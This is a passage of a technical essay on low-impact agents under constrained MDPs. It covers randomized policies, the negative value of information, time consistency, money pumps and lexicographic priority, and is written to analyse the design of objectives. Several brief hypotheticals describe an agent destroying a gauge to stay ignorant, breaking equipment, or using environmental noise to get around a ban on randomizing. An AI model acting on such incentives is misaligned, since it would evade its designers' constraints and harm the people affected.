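Szepesvári gives an even smaller example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 point on each of two scores. In the left state it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second. The agent must maximize its expected first score while keeping its expected second score at zero or above.

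Let β be the probability of starting on the left, and q the probability that the agent moves right from there. The expected scores are

first: (1 − β) + βq
second: (1 − β) − βq.

If β is above 0.5, the constraint limits q to at most (1 − β)/β. With β = 0.8, the best policy moves right a quarter of the time and has an expected first score of 0.4. Always moving right breaks the constraint, and never moving scores only 0.2. With β = 0.51, the best policy moves right 96% of the time and scores 0.98. A deterministic agent would have to stay and score 0.49, the lowest any policy can get.

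The best behavior in the left state depends on β, the chance that the agent starts there. Similarly, in the earlier example, the neighbor's coin toss changed the agent's choice between Light and Thorough.

As with Light and Thorough at λ = 50, the correct weight leaves the agent indifferent. If the agent maximizes the first score plus λ times the second, moving right from the left state earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent therefore always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At the correct weight, λ = 1, every value of q gives the same total. But with β = 0.8, any q above 0.25 breaks the constraint, and any q below 0.25 gives up some of the first score unnecessarily.

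Szepesvári turns this into a general argument. With the weight fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic best policy. If every policy that is best at the correct weight also solved the constrained problem, some deterministic policy would solve it. No deterministic policy does in this example, so a policy can be best at the correct weight without solving the constrained problem.

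### How much randomization is enough

For the five plans, one coin toss at the start is enough. An agent that acts over many steps can also randomize at each step. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a survey of strategies for such problems, notes that the two methods are equivalent if the agent's memory is unlimited but not if it is finite.

Main and Randour prove that if all the expected totals are finite, an agent can match any randomized policy on d totals by choosing at random, at the start, among at most d + 1 deterministic policies. Success and impact are two totals, so three policies are always enough. Matching the least-impact policy takes only two, because its pair (s, I) is on the edge of the set of attainable pairs, and every point on that edge is on a line segment between the pairs of two deterministic policies.

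Beutler and Ross (1985) proved the classical theorem in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. Their system runs indefinitely and earns a long-run average reward, with a limit on one long-run average cost. It has finitely many states and a compact set of actions, which may be continuous. One state must also be reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy. Suppose the policies with the highest reward break the limit, and some deterministic policy satisfies it with room to spare. Then the best policy is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies at every step by tossing a biased coin. In a note added in proof, they report that the agent needs to randomize in only one state, between two actions.

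Beutler and Ross warn that tossing a coin at every step does not simply average the long-run behavior of the two policies. A planner that does this has to search for the right bias, while one that tosses once at the start can calculate it as above.

Ross extended the result to K constraints in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989), showing that the agent never needs to randomize in more than K states. The rewards and costs are again long-run averages. The result also assumes that the states and actions are finite and that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

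Feinberg and Shwartz proved a similar bound for discounted rewards in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), allowing countably many states and compact sets of actions. If some policy satisfies all M constraints, there is a best policy that uses one action per state, as a deterministic policy does, plus at most M extra actions in total. An agent following this policy might still choose at random every time it returned to the same state, perhaps infinitely often, so they also describe a best policy that stops randomizing after some step.

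A simple case helps explain why one constraint requires randomizing only one choice. Suppose chance puts the agent in one of many situations, and in each it can do a quick job or a careful one. To reach p with the least impact, the agent should first be careful where care adds the most success per unit of impact, then in the next best situation, and so on. Being careful in the last situation it needs will usually take it past p. It can reach p exactly by choosing between the two jobs at random, with the right odds, in that situation alone.

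### When a low average hides a drastic act

At p = 0.99, the best mixture has an expected impact of 55, but the agent takes either Thorough, with an impact of 5, or Drastic, with an impact of 100. Drastic is slightly more likely.

Randomization does not cause this in the original table, because Drastic is the only single plan that reaches 0.99. But suppose the designer adds a sixth plan, Heavy, with a success probability of 0.99 and an impact of 60. An agent limited to single plans would take Heavy. An agent that could randomize would still prefer the mixture, because its expected impact is only 55. It would replace a certain impact of 60 with a better-than-even chance of 100.

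Randomizing is easiest to justify when an agent does the same task many times. If it fills 1,000 cauldrons at p = 0.95, the mixture of Light and Thorough fills about 950, with a total impact of about 3,500. Medium would fill about 960, with a total impact of 4,500. The agent could also avoid randomizing by using Thorough five times and Light three times in every eight jobs. Ross proved that with a single constraint on long-run averages, a non-random round-robin policy is also optimal.

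This defense assumes that impacts add up across jobs and that one large impact is no worse than the same total spread over many jobs. At p = 0.99, an agent with ten jobs has a more than 99.9% chance of taking Drastic at least once. Even at p = 0.981, where the expected impact per job is only 10, the chance of at least one Drastic in a hundred jobs is above 99%. If Drastic floods a valley, the uneventful jobs do not make up for it.

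Randomizing is harder to defend for a single high-stakes task. The owner who asked for 95% has a three-in-eight chance of getting Light, which the agent knows will fail one time in ten. The 95% is an average over the mixture, and the owner gets only one draw. The agent must also abide by the result of the draw, and it may have reason not to.

Another objection to randomizing concerns accountability. Szepesvári remarks that it is often hard to get people to accept randomization, for example when dice decide what each website customer sees. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make each decision reproducible, but nobody could tell the customer why it was made. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes.

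### Ways to rule out the drastic act

A designer could exclude Drastic by capping the impact of every plan that the coin can select, but the agent could then succeed with a probability of at most 0.98. A cap on expected impact can still allow Drastic. With p = 0.985, a mixture that takes Drastic 26% of the time has an expected impact of 30, so it passes a ceiling of 50 that Drastic alone would fail.

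A single plan's impact is also an average over its possible runs, so the designer may want to limit the impact of each run. McMahan distinguishes an *almost-sure constraint*, which limits the total in every possible run, from an *anytime constraint*, which limits the running total at every moment. The difference matters if the agent can undo an impact, for example by refilling a well it has drained. Either rule could exclude a useful plan because of one very unlikely accident. A limit on the worst moment can also make weights unreliable. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a small MDP in which a constraint on peak cost leaves a duality gap even though the agent may randomize.

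A softer rule limits the probability of a large impact. Suppose the agent may exceed an impact of 50 with a probability of at most 1%, and each plan's impact is exactly the figure in the table. The highest success probability it can reach is then

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.98019,

so p = 0.99 is again out of reach. The rule also treats an impact of 51 and an impact of five million alike.

The third option is to forbid randomization. The agent then chooses Medium at p = 0.95. At p = 0.99, it chooses Heavy if that plan is available. Otherwise the ban makes matters worse, because the agent takes Drastic every time instead of about half the time. The ban therefore helps only if the agent has a moderate plan to fall back on.

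An agent may also be able to get around the ban on randomizing by using the environment's noise in place of a coin flip. For instance, it could take Drastic whenever the last digits of a temperature reading fall in a certain range. This policy is deterministic, but it is no easier to justify to the people who live downstream than a randomized one. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) covers *atomless* problems, in which no exact state ever has a positive probability, as when the agent measures a continuously varying temperature. It proves that in these problems, for every randomized policy, some deterministic policy has the same expected totals.

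### The price of deterministic policies

Where the ban on randomizing binds, it directly raises the expected impact. For the original five plans, the increase is 1 unit at p = 0.95 and 45 units at p = 0.99. These increases are the duality gaps, which also arise in engineering. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026) describes how to switch roadside communication units on and off to save energy while maintaining a required level of service, and attributes the remaining gap to allowing only deterministic policies.

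Memory can replace some of the randomness, as it does in the eight-job schedule. But *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) points out that the best policies may need arbitrarily large memory if they can't randomize. If the agent can use neither memory nor randomness, finding a best policy is NP-complete even for two objectives, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

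With more constraints, it can be hard even to find out whether any deterministic policy satisfies them. The proof, which Szepesvári explains and credits to Feinberg, uses *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is an NP-complete problem.

To turn the network into an MDP, let each point be a state and each outgoing link an action. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point, and a reward loses half its value with each step of delay. If the agent returns to the start every m steps, its total reward is

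1 + (1/2)^m + (1/2)^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − (1/2)^m).

A minimum and a maximum constraint together require the total to be exactly 1/(1 − (1/2)^N), where N is the number of points. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same link each time it is at a given point, so it can reach this total only by returning to the start after exactly N steps. It cannot visit any other point twice before returning, because it would then repeat that loop forever. It must follow a Hamiltonian cycle, so a method for checking whether such a policy can meet the constraints would also detect Hamiltonian cycles.

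Randomizing between two policies removes the difficulty. With three points, the required total is 8/7. If one policy returns every two steps and another never returns, the first earns 4/3 and the second earns 1. Choosing the first with probability 3/7 and the second otherwise gives an expected total of exactly 8/7, whether or not the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The low-impact goal has only one constraint, which makes it easier to check whether any policy reaches p. The planner can calculate the highest attainable success probability, s*, as in an ordinary MDP, and compare it with p. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that this problem is NP-hard for constrained discounted MDPs, and McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*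 that it is NP-hard even with one constraint. In the example with many situations, an agent that cannot randomize has to choose the situations in which to do the careful job so that it reaches p with the least total impact. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

Approximate solutions are easier to compute. In the 2024 paper, McMahan gives an algorithm for finite problems with a fixed number of steps and a single constraint, which may apply to an average, to every run or to every moment. With impact as a negative reward, the algorithm finds a deterministic policy that meets the success threshold and has an expected impact within ε of the lowest such a policy can achieve. The agent is given a target for the total reward and sets a new target for each possible next state, so that the new targets average out to the reward it still needs. Rounding the targets keeps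 their number manageable. The running time is polynomial, but the proven bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states.

The 2024 method does not cover what McMahan calls chance constraints, which limit the probability that a total such as impact exceeds a budget. A success threshold limits an expected total, so it is not a chance constraint in this sense. The 2025 algorithm covers both kinds of constraint, and combinations of them, if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs are bounded. McMahan describes it as the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints. A designer could use it to combine a success threshold with a limit on the probability of a large impact.

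The policy may violate each constraint by up to ε, but its expected impact is no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies them all. A designer who insists on a success probability of at least 0.98 could set the target at 0.98 + ε to allow for the violation. But Drastic is the only single plan in the table with a success probability above 0.98, so even with a tiny ε, the guarantee would allow an impact of up to 100.

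## What happens when the agent learns something new or reconsiders?

An agent that reapplies the same threshold p whenever its situation changes may abandon its own plan, accept extra impact to avoid free information, or never act at all. It can avoid these problems by tracking how much of its permitted failure probability is left, but then it must sometimes go ahead knowing that its chance of success is below p.

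### Tossing the coin again

At p = 0.95, the least-impact policy is to toss a biased coin between Light and Thorough. If the coin selects Light, the agent's plan has a success probability of 0.90, which violates the constraint. If it selects Thorough, the plan satisfies the constraint but has an impact of 5, and another toss would lower the expected impact to 3.5. Either way, an agent that solves its problem again after each toss will toss again. If it can toss without penalty and has no deadline, it never acts, so its success probability is zero.

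With a deadline, the agent eventually has no time left to toss. It then compares single plans and takes Medium, whatever the last toss showed. An agent that foresees this takes Medium at once. An impact penalty on each toss stops the tossing only if it is large enough. If each toss adds less than one unit of impact, tossing still looks better than Medium to an agent without foresight, so the agent keeps tossing and its total impact grows. Randomizing therefore reduces impact by one unit only if the agent abides by the result of the toss.

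*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses a problem with a similar difficulty. An agent receives an endless series of better and better offers, but loses out if it never stops accepting them. It could randomize at each step, with a small probability of stopping. But Gustafsson notes that when the result is to stop, the agent may want to randomize again.

People do abide by coin tosses. Gustafsson discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat for two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than just give it to either. When Abigail wins, the mother has no wish to toss again. Gustafsson's explanation is that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The low-impact agent has no such reason not to toss again, because filling the cauldron after a coin toss leads to the same outcome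 as filling it without one.

### When free information makes the agent worse off

News from outside can disrupt a plan in the same way. Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the agent has only these two plans:

| Plan | Success if easy | Success if hard | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Y | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |

An agent that doesn't know whether its task is easy or hard chooses X, which succeeds with probability 0.95. If it finds out before choosing and must reach p = 0.95 in each case, it takes X when the task is easy and Y when it is hard, so its average impact rises from 1 to 3. The agent would therefore accept up to two extra units of impact to stay ignorant, for example by smashing the gauge that measures the difficulty. If it can toss a coin between X and Y in the hard case, its average impact is 2, and it would still accept up to one extra unit.

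The informed agent also succeeds every time instead of 95% of the time, but it gives no value to success above p. An expected-utility maximizer that accepts 60 units of impact per unit of success probability counts this gain. It makes exactly the same choices, taking X when it is ignorant, and X or Y when it knows which case it faces. However, its score λs − I rises from

60 × 0.95 − 1 = 56 to 60 × 1 − 3 = 57,

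so it would accept up to one unit of impact to learn the difficulty. The two agents behave identically with and without the information, yet one wants it and the other wants to avoid it.

The loss disappears if the threshold applies only to the overall success rate. The agent can then ignore the information and take X in both cases, so learning the difficulty can't make it worse off. But when it learns that the task is hard, it has to take X, with a 0.9 chance of success, even though Y would be certain to work.

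### Blau's dilemma

Management scientists argued about this effect for more than a decade. They measure the value of information by how much it improves the best achievable result. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the improvement from learning the uncertain quantity exactly, and the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the improvement from an imperfect test. Normally neither is negative, because a planner can ignore what it learns, and EVSI is no greater than EVPI. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained program in which

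0 > EVSI > EVPI.

Plans X and Y can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a test detects half of the hard tasks and never gives a false alarm. It flags a quarter of all tasks, and the agent uses Y for those. An unflagged task is easy with probability 2/3, so X succeeds with probability

2/3 + 1/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.967,

and the agent uses X. Its average impact is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, one unit more than without the test. EVSI is therefore −1 and EVPI is −2. Better information does more harm because it reveals more of the cases in which X falls short.

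Charnes and Cooper, who invented the method, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated the dilemma into two parts, the negative values and their reversed order. They also complained that Blau used it to support broad philosophical objections that he hinted at but did not develop. *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (LaValle, 1986) addressed the technical question and compared the best achievable results under various assumptions about what the planner knows.

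*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* had broadened the criticism in 1981. Its review of published applications found little evidence that people used the method with the necessary care. It also built on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence of programs. The two agents that make the same choices but disagree about information show why this distinction matters. In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied that the critics had analyzed their own simple example incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* that this issue was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

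Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, tried to fit chance constraints into Bayesian decision theory, in which a planner updates probabilities on evidence and maximizes expected utility. The planner knows the general form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan derived formulas for the value of the sample, first in models that allow corrective action later and then in chance-constrained models, and the anomalies disappear under this treatment.

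LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that Jagannathan had replaced the chance-constrained program with a utility-maximization problem that is not equivalent to it, so the good behavior of the second problem did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan replied in *Response* that LaValle relied on an incorrectly stated result, which supposedly required the utility function to be linear in one of its arguments, and gave a counterexample. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) uses one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

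Plans X and Y support LaValle's main objection, whether or not the point about linearity is right. With λ = 60, the utility-maximizing agent chooses the same plans as the constrained agent, but it values perfect information at +1 instead of −2. Replacing the constraint with a utility function removes the negative value of information by changing the agent's goal.

### Why any violation of independence has this effect

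*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that violating the independence axiom leads to the same aversion to information. In the earlier example, the neighbor fills the cauldron if a coin lands heads. Suppose the agent may look at the coin before choosing between Light and Thorough.

If the agent looks and sees tails, it takes Thorough, so looking has an expected impact of 2.5. If it doesn't look, it takes Light, with an expected impact of 0.5. Both options satisfy the threshold, so the agent doesn't look, because that has the lower expected impact.

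Wakker shows that any violation of independence can be used to construct a choice in which the agent declines free information, assuming that the agent can compare any two lotteries and has transitive preferences. Under these assumptions, an agent that never declines free information must therefore satisfy independence. Expected-utility maximizers never decline it.

The argument depends on the agent being unable to commit to its later choice in advance. Before the toss, the agent would like to commit to choosing Light if the coin lands tails, and if it could, looking would do no harm. Wakker assumes that the agent foresees what it will do after looking, but not that it approves. Assuming that it always approves of its later choices would make the argument circular, because that assumption is more or less equivalent to independence.

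Wakker also assumes that information changes only probabilities. People may avoid news because they fear it or want to escape responsibility, and he would include such motives in the description of the outcomes. He concedes that this too can look circular, since a defender of independence could explain away every violation by citing some side effect of the news. This worry hardly applies to the constrained agent, because its aversion to information follows from the success probabilities and impacts alone.

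### Why a plan can stop being optimal

Most methods for planning over several steps rely on Bellman's *principle of optimality*. After an optimal policy's first decision, the rest of the policy must be optimal from whatever state results. A planner can therefore work backwards from the end and find the best action in each state.

The principle can fail in constrained MDPs. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, explain this with a counterexample from earlier work. An agent must keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state at or below 0.125. From the starting state i, it has a 50% chance of entering a region where the risk is 0.2 and it has no choices to make. Otherwise it reaches state j, where it can take action a, with a risk of 0.05 and a cost of 20, or action b, with a risk of 0.1 and a cost of 10. The total risk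 from i is

with a: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125
with b: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

At i, the agent must therefore plan to take a. If it reaches j and solves the problem again with the same limit, b is within the limit and costs half as much. An agent that reconsiders in this way runs a total risk of 0.15, which breaks its original constraint. With plans X and Y, reconsidering instead made the agent more careful than the overall threshold required.

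Many reinforcement learning papers avoid the problem by assuming that, under every policy, the system eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Misra and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when a run can end in either a target set or an unsafe set. The assumption also fails for a low-impact task, since the task can end in success or failure.

### Carrying the failure allowance forward

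To restore the principle, the agent can treat its remaining permission to fail as part of its state. Let r be the *failure allowance*, the highest probability of failure that the agent may still accept. It starts at 1 − p. Before each step, the agent assigns an allowance r(z) to every state z that might come next, subject to

Σ P(z) r(z) ≤ r,

where P(z) is the probability of reaching z under the action it chooses. A run that ends in failure needs a final allowance of 1, and a run that ends in success needs 0. The planner then finds the least expected impact for each combination of state and allowance, working backwards as usual. Here are the allowances that keep the original plan optimal in the examples so far:

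| Example | Initial allowance | Later allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between Light and Thorough | 0.05 | 0.10 after Light, 0.02 after Thorough |
| Plans X and Y | 0.05 | 0 if easy, 0.10 if hard |
| Neighbor's coin toss | 0.05 | 0 on heads, 0.10 on tails |
| States i and j | 0.125 | 0.20 in the region without choices, 0.05 at j |

When the agent solves the problem again, it now gets the same plan. If the biased coin selects Light, a success probability of 0.90 is enough. If it selects Thorough, the agent needs 0.98, and it can't reach that with an expected impact below 5 by tossing again. At j, action b's risk of 0.1 exceeds the allowance of 0.05.

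Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, prove that this works for constraints on the final state, including constraints on a probability. They call a solution *time consistent* if the rest of it stays optimal at every later stage. Earlier work achieved time consistency by replacing the state with a probability distribution over states, which usually made the calculation impractical. Carpentier and colleagues need only one extra number per constraint if the random disturbances at different steps are independent and take finitely many values. The number may go up or down at each step, but its expected change is zero.

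A Lagrange multiplier does not achieve the same thing. Carpentier and colleagues explain that it can produce a rule that takes only the current state as input, but which rule it produces depends on where the agent started and how strict the constraint was. A planner who starts from a later state with the same limit may therefore get a different rule.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply an allowance to a problem called "squander or save". A gambler has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep the probability of bankruptcy at or below 0.3. The choices after the draw are:

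| Result and choice | Satisfaction | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose and save | 10 | 0.2 |

The best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its total risk of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.3, and its average satisfaction is 14. A gambler who applies the limit of 0.3 again after the draw saves in both cases and averages 12. Chow and Pavone give 12 as the optimum for their own method, but this appears to be a mistake. The better plan is permitted if the risk allowance is 1 after a win, which lets the winner go bankrupt for certain, and 0.2 after a loss.

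A carried allowance also determines when a low-impact agent can give up. Suppose the agent follows Medium and the cauldron is still empty, which happens in 4% of cases. If it applies p = 0.95 afresh, it needs a new plan with a 95% chance of success. If only Drastic is still available, it takes Drastic, which raises the total expected impact from 4.5 to 4.5 + 0.04 × 100 = 8.5. An agent with a carried allowance can stop, because its plan already allowed for failure in this case. However, the allowance gives it no reason to try one more bucket, even though many owners would want it to.

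Misra and colleagues object to such remedies, arguing that a safety guarantee should not depend on earlier outcomes and that working out which choices remain permissible at each step adds computation. They instead impose the limit from every state, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, and treat the agent and the multipliers as opponents in a game. For plans X and Y, this means using Y whenever the task is hard, which is wasteful if the owner only wants 95% of tasks done.

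A constraint on the spread of outcomes can lead a planner to choose a higher cost than necessary. In another example from Chow and Pavone, a first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a second stage costs at least 10. If the planner always chooses 10 in the second stage, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on the variance is lower than that, the planner chooses 20 in the second stage whenever the first stage cost 0, so that the total is always 20. A low-impact agent with a limit on the variance of its impact could likewise cause damage on purpose when its early impact happened to be low.

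### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson opens with a professor whose preferences among three contracts form a cycle. A dean charges the professor $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, and after three swaps the professor is back at the first contract and $60 poorer. Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility, including independence, with more careful versions in which the agent knows all the offers in advance.

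The pump for independence, applied to the constrained goal, uses the neighbor's coin again. The agent intends to use Light if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, someone offers to lock it into Light. Accepting adds one unit of impact whichever way the coin lands. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, it can still switch to Thorough.

The agent knows that it would switch, so its expected impact is 2.5 if it refuses the lock and 1.5 if it accepts. Both options satisfy the threshold, so the agent accepts. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, it ends up with one unit more impact than if it had refused both offers. It would accept any lock that added less than two units.

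This can happen without an exploiter. If Thorough required a pump, the agent would break it before the toss, as long as breaking it had an impact below 2.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. It needs few other assumptions, because the constrained agent strictly prefers Thorough to Light but strictly prefers Light to Thorough once free success is mixed in. Violations involving indifference require a more elaborate argument.

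This pump does not work against the older goal that caps the outcome, because that goal satisfies independence. The goal does violate continuity, but Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Some agents that violate continuity will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of getting something better. An agent that ranks plans by success probability first would accept 100 units of impact to raise that probability by one in a billion. It suffers no sure loss, because it gets the higher probability in return, but Gustafsson considers such behavior fanatical.

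### Sticking to the original plan

A common reply to money pumps is that an agent can adopt a plan and stick to it, even where it would otherwise choose differently. This is *resolute choice*, an idea associated with the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent refuses the lock, and if the coin lands tails, it uses Light as planned. It would also be willing to look at the coin, and it would follow the results of its own tosses.

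Gustafsson examines and rejects six versions of resolute choice. If the agent follows the plan while preferring to deviate, it acts against its preferences at the moment of choice. If it revises its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the loss by abandoning the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. If adopting a plan makes deviation impossible, the agent has an option that the original problem left out, and someone could make that option too costly to use.

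The agent might instead care about keeping to its plan for its own sake, either directly or through a higher-order preference. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons no longer hold, much as money already spent is no reason to continue a project. In the mildest version, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, but this doesn't help on tails because the agent does prefer to deviate there.

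These objections concern whether the preferences are rational, but a designer mainly needs to know what the agent will do. A designer can have a program compute a policy once and then follow it without solving the problem again. Such a program can't deviate from its policy, which is an ordinary design choice that the designer makes before anyone can offer a lock.

A carried allowance goes further, because the agent can reconsider as often as it likes and still reach the same answer. Gustafsson's question about past plans still applies: if the coin lands tails, why should the agent care what would have happened on heads? It should care only if the designer meant the 95% to cover both results together. Otherwise, the allowance of 0.10 on tails is a mistake, even if the agent sticks to it consistently.

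Both remedies also work only if the agent foresaw what it might learn. Suppose it finds a crack in the cauldron, to which it had assigned zero probability. The original plan doesn't cover the crack, and the agent has set aside no allowance for it. Someone has to choose a new threshold, and going back to p = 0.95 would restore the full allowance regardless of how much risk the agent had already taken.

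## Is strict priority the limit of ever smaller weights on impact?

For any finite list of plans, a small enough weight on impact makes the agent choose as if the task had strict priority. But how small the weight must be depends on the list, so no single weight works for every problem, and with infinitely many plans there may be no weight that works. If the agent gets no credit for a probability of success above p, a moderate weight reproduces the constrained optimum, but the objective is then no longer an expected utility.

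### A cut-off for every finite list

Suppose the agent maximizes

s − εI,

where ε is a positive weight on impact. This is the earlier score λs − I divided by λ, with ε = 1/λ, so it is an expected utility. A finished task adds 1 to an outcome's utility, and each unit of impact subtracts ε.

Let A be the plan that the lexicographic ranking without a cap puts first, and let B be any other plan. If B is just as likely to succeed as A, it has at least as much impact, so A scores at least as well for every ε. If B is less likely to succeed and has at least as much impact, A always scores higher. If B is less likely to succeed but has less impact, A scores higher exactly when

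ε < (s(A) − s(B)) / (I(A) − I(B)).

Each of these ratios is positive, and because there are finitely many plans, there is a smallest ratio. For any ε below that ratio, no plan scores higher than A.

In the table of five plans, A is Drastic. The ratios are about 0.01 for Nothing, 0.001 for Light, 0.0004 for Medium and 0.0002 for Thorough, so the agent chooses Drastic whenever ε is below 0.0002. Allowing mixtures doesn't change the cut-off, because a mixture's score is the average of the scores of its plans.

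So for a finite list, shrinking the weight ε on impact does lead to strict priority, but for the older goal, which caps the outcome without limiting the effort to reach it. If a designer keeps lowering ε to protect the task, the river eventually gets dammed.

### No weight works for every problem

Now add a sixth plan, Extreme, with a success probability of 0.9991 and an impact of 1,000,000. The lexicographic ranking puts it first. To choose it over Drastic, the agent needs

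ε < 0.0001 / 999,900,

which is about one in ten billion. An agent with ε = 0.0001 made the lexicographic choice from the original table, but it stays with Drastic when Extreme becomes available.

The same thing can happen to any agent of this kind, whatever positive ε the designer picks. A plan might raise the success probability by some small amount g and the impact by more than g/ε. The agent would reject that plan, but the lexicographic ranking would put it first.

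The designer could rule this out by assuming that impact never exceeds some maximum and that any two different success probabilities differ by at least d. Then every ε below d divided by the maximum impact works. A bounded impact measure would supply the maximum. The minimum difference d is harder to justify, because a plan can usually be varied in small ways that change its chance of success only slightly.

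In automated planning, *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proved both halves of this result for a penalty on failure. In its model, an agent that cannot or does not want to reach its goal may quit by incurring a penalty D, which plays the role of 1/ε. If one policy is more likely to reach the goal than another, it ranks higher for every sufficiently large D. One sufficient value, given in the proof, is the more reliable policy's cost (here, its impact) divided by the difference in success probability. For Drastic and Thorough this is 100/0.019, or about 5,263. The formula overshoots the exact cut-off of 5,000 because it ignores Thorough's impact of 5.

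They also prove that for every D there is a problem in which the penalty gives the wrong ranking. Suppose D = 5,000, and one action is certain to reach the goal at a cost of 6,000, while another costs 1 and succeeds 90% of the time. The agent prefers quitting, which costs 5,000, to the first action. It prefers the second action to quitting, because the second action's expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 501. Strict priority requires the first action because it is certain to reach the goal.

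Raising the discount factor has the same limitation. Freire and Delgado show that if reaching the goal is rewarded, a discount factor close enough to 1 favors the policy that is more likely to reach it. But no fixed discount factor does so in every problem.

Freire and Delgado's simulations suggest that the penalty may have to be very large. Their agent has to cross a river above a waterfall, either by swimming or by walking to a distant bridge. The bridge route always succeeds and costs 201. They tried penalties of up to 10,000, and apparently none sent the agent to the bridge. This is probably because swimming from far enough upstream carries only a tiny risk of being swept over the waterfall, so even a large penalty adds little to the average cost of swimming.

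Freire and Delgado do not think the agent should take the bridge regardless of cost. They prove that strict priority can add an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the chance of success, and they argue that a planner should accept a little more risk if doing so greatly reduces cost. They see strict priority as the problem, as does anyone who holds the fourth aim, which is not to accept a huge impact for a tiny gain.

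### Infinitely many plans

An agent that can vary its effort continuously has infinitely many plans, and there may then be no smallest ratio to provide a cut-off. On the earlier frontier s = 1 − exp(−I), the score

1 − exp(−I) − εI

is highest when exp(−I) = ε. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 1 − ε and has an impact of ln(1/ε), which grows without bound as ε shrinks. The growth is slow here, but it is much faster if success approaches certainty more gradually. With s = 1 − 1/(1 + I), the best impact is 1/√ε − 1.

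| ε | Impact if s = 1 − exp(−I) | Impact if s = 1 − 1/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |

In both cases, more impact always brings a little more success, so the lexicographic ranking has no best plan for the agent's choices to converge to.

Even when a best plan exists, the agent may only approach it. Suppose the most careful plan succeeds for certain with an impact of 1, and reducing its impact by t reduces its chance of success by only t². The score is then

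1 − t² − ε(1 − t),

which is highest at t = ε/2. Strict priority requires t = 0, but the agent always cuts a little impact, because for small enough t the saving εt is larger than the loss t². With ε = 0.01, it has an impact of 0.995 and succeeds with probability 0.999975. Few designers would worry about such a difference.

The gap can also be large. Suppose we replace the t = 0 plan with one that has an impact of 100 and is the only plan certain to succeed. The lexicographic ranking chooses the new plan. An agent with a small ε still chooses t = ε/2, because the new plan scores only 1 − 100ε. As ε approaches zero, the agent's impact and success probability both approach 1, but it never chooses the plan that strict priority requires. Most people would probably prefer the agent's choice.

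### With a cap, a moderate weight is enough

The weight does not have to vanish if the agent stops getting credit for success at the threshold. Suppose it maximizes

min(s, p) − εI

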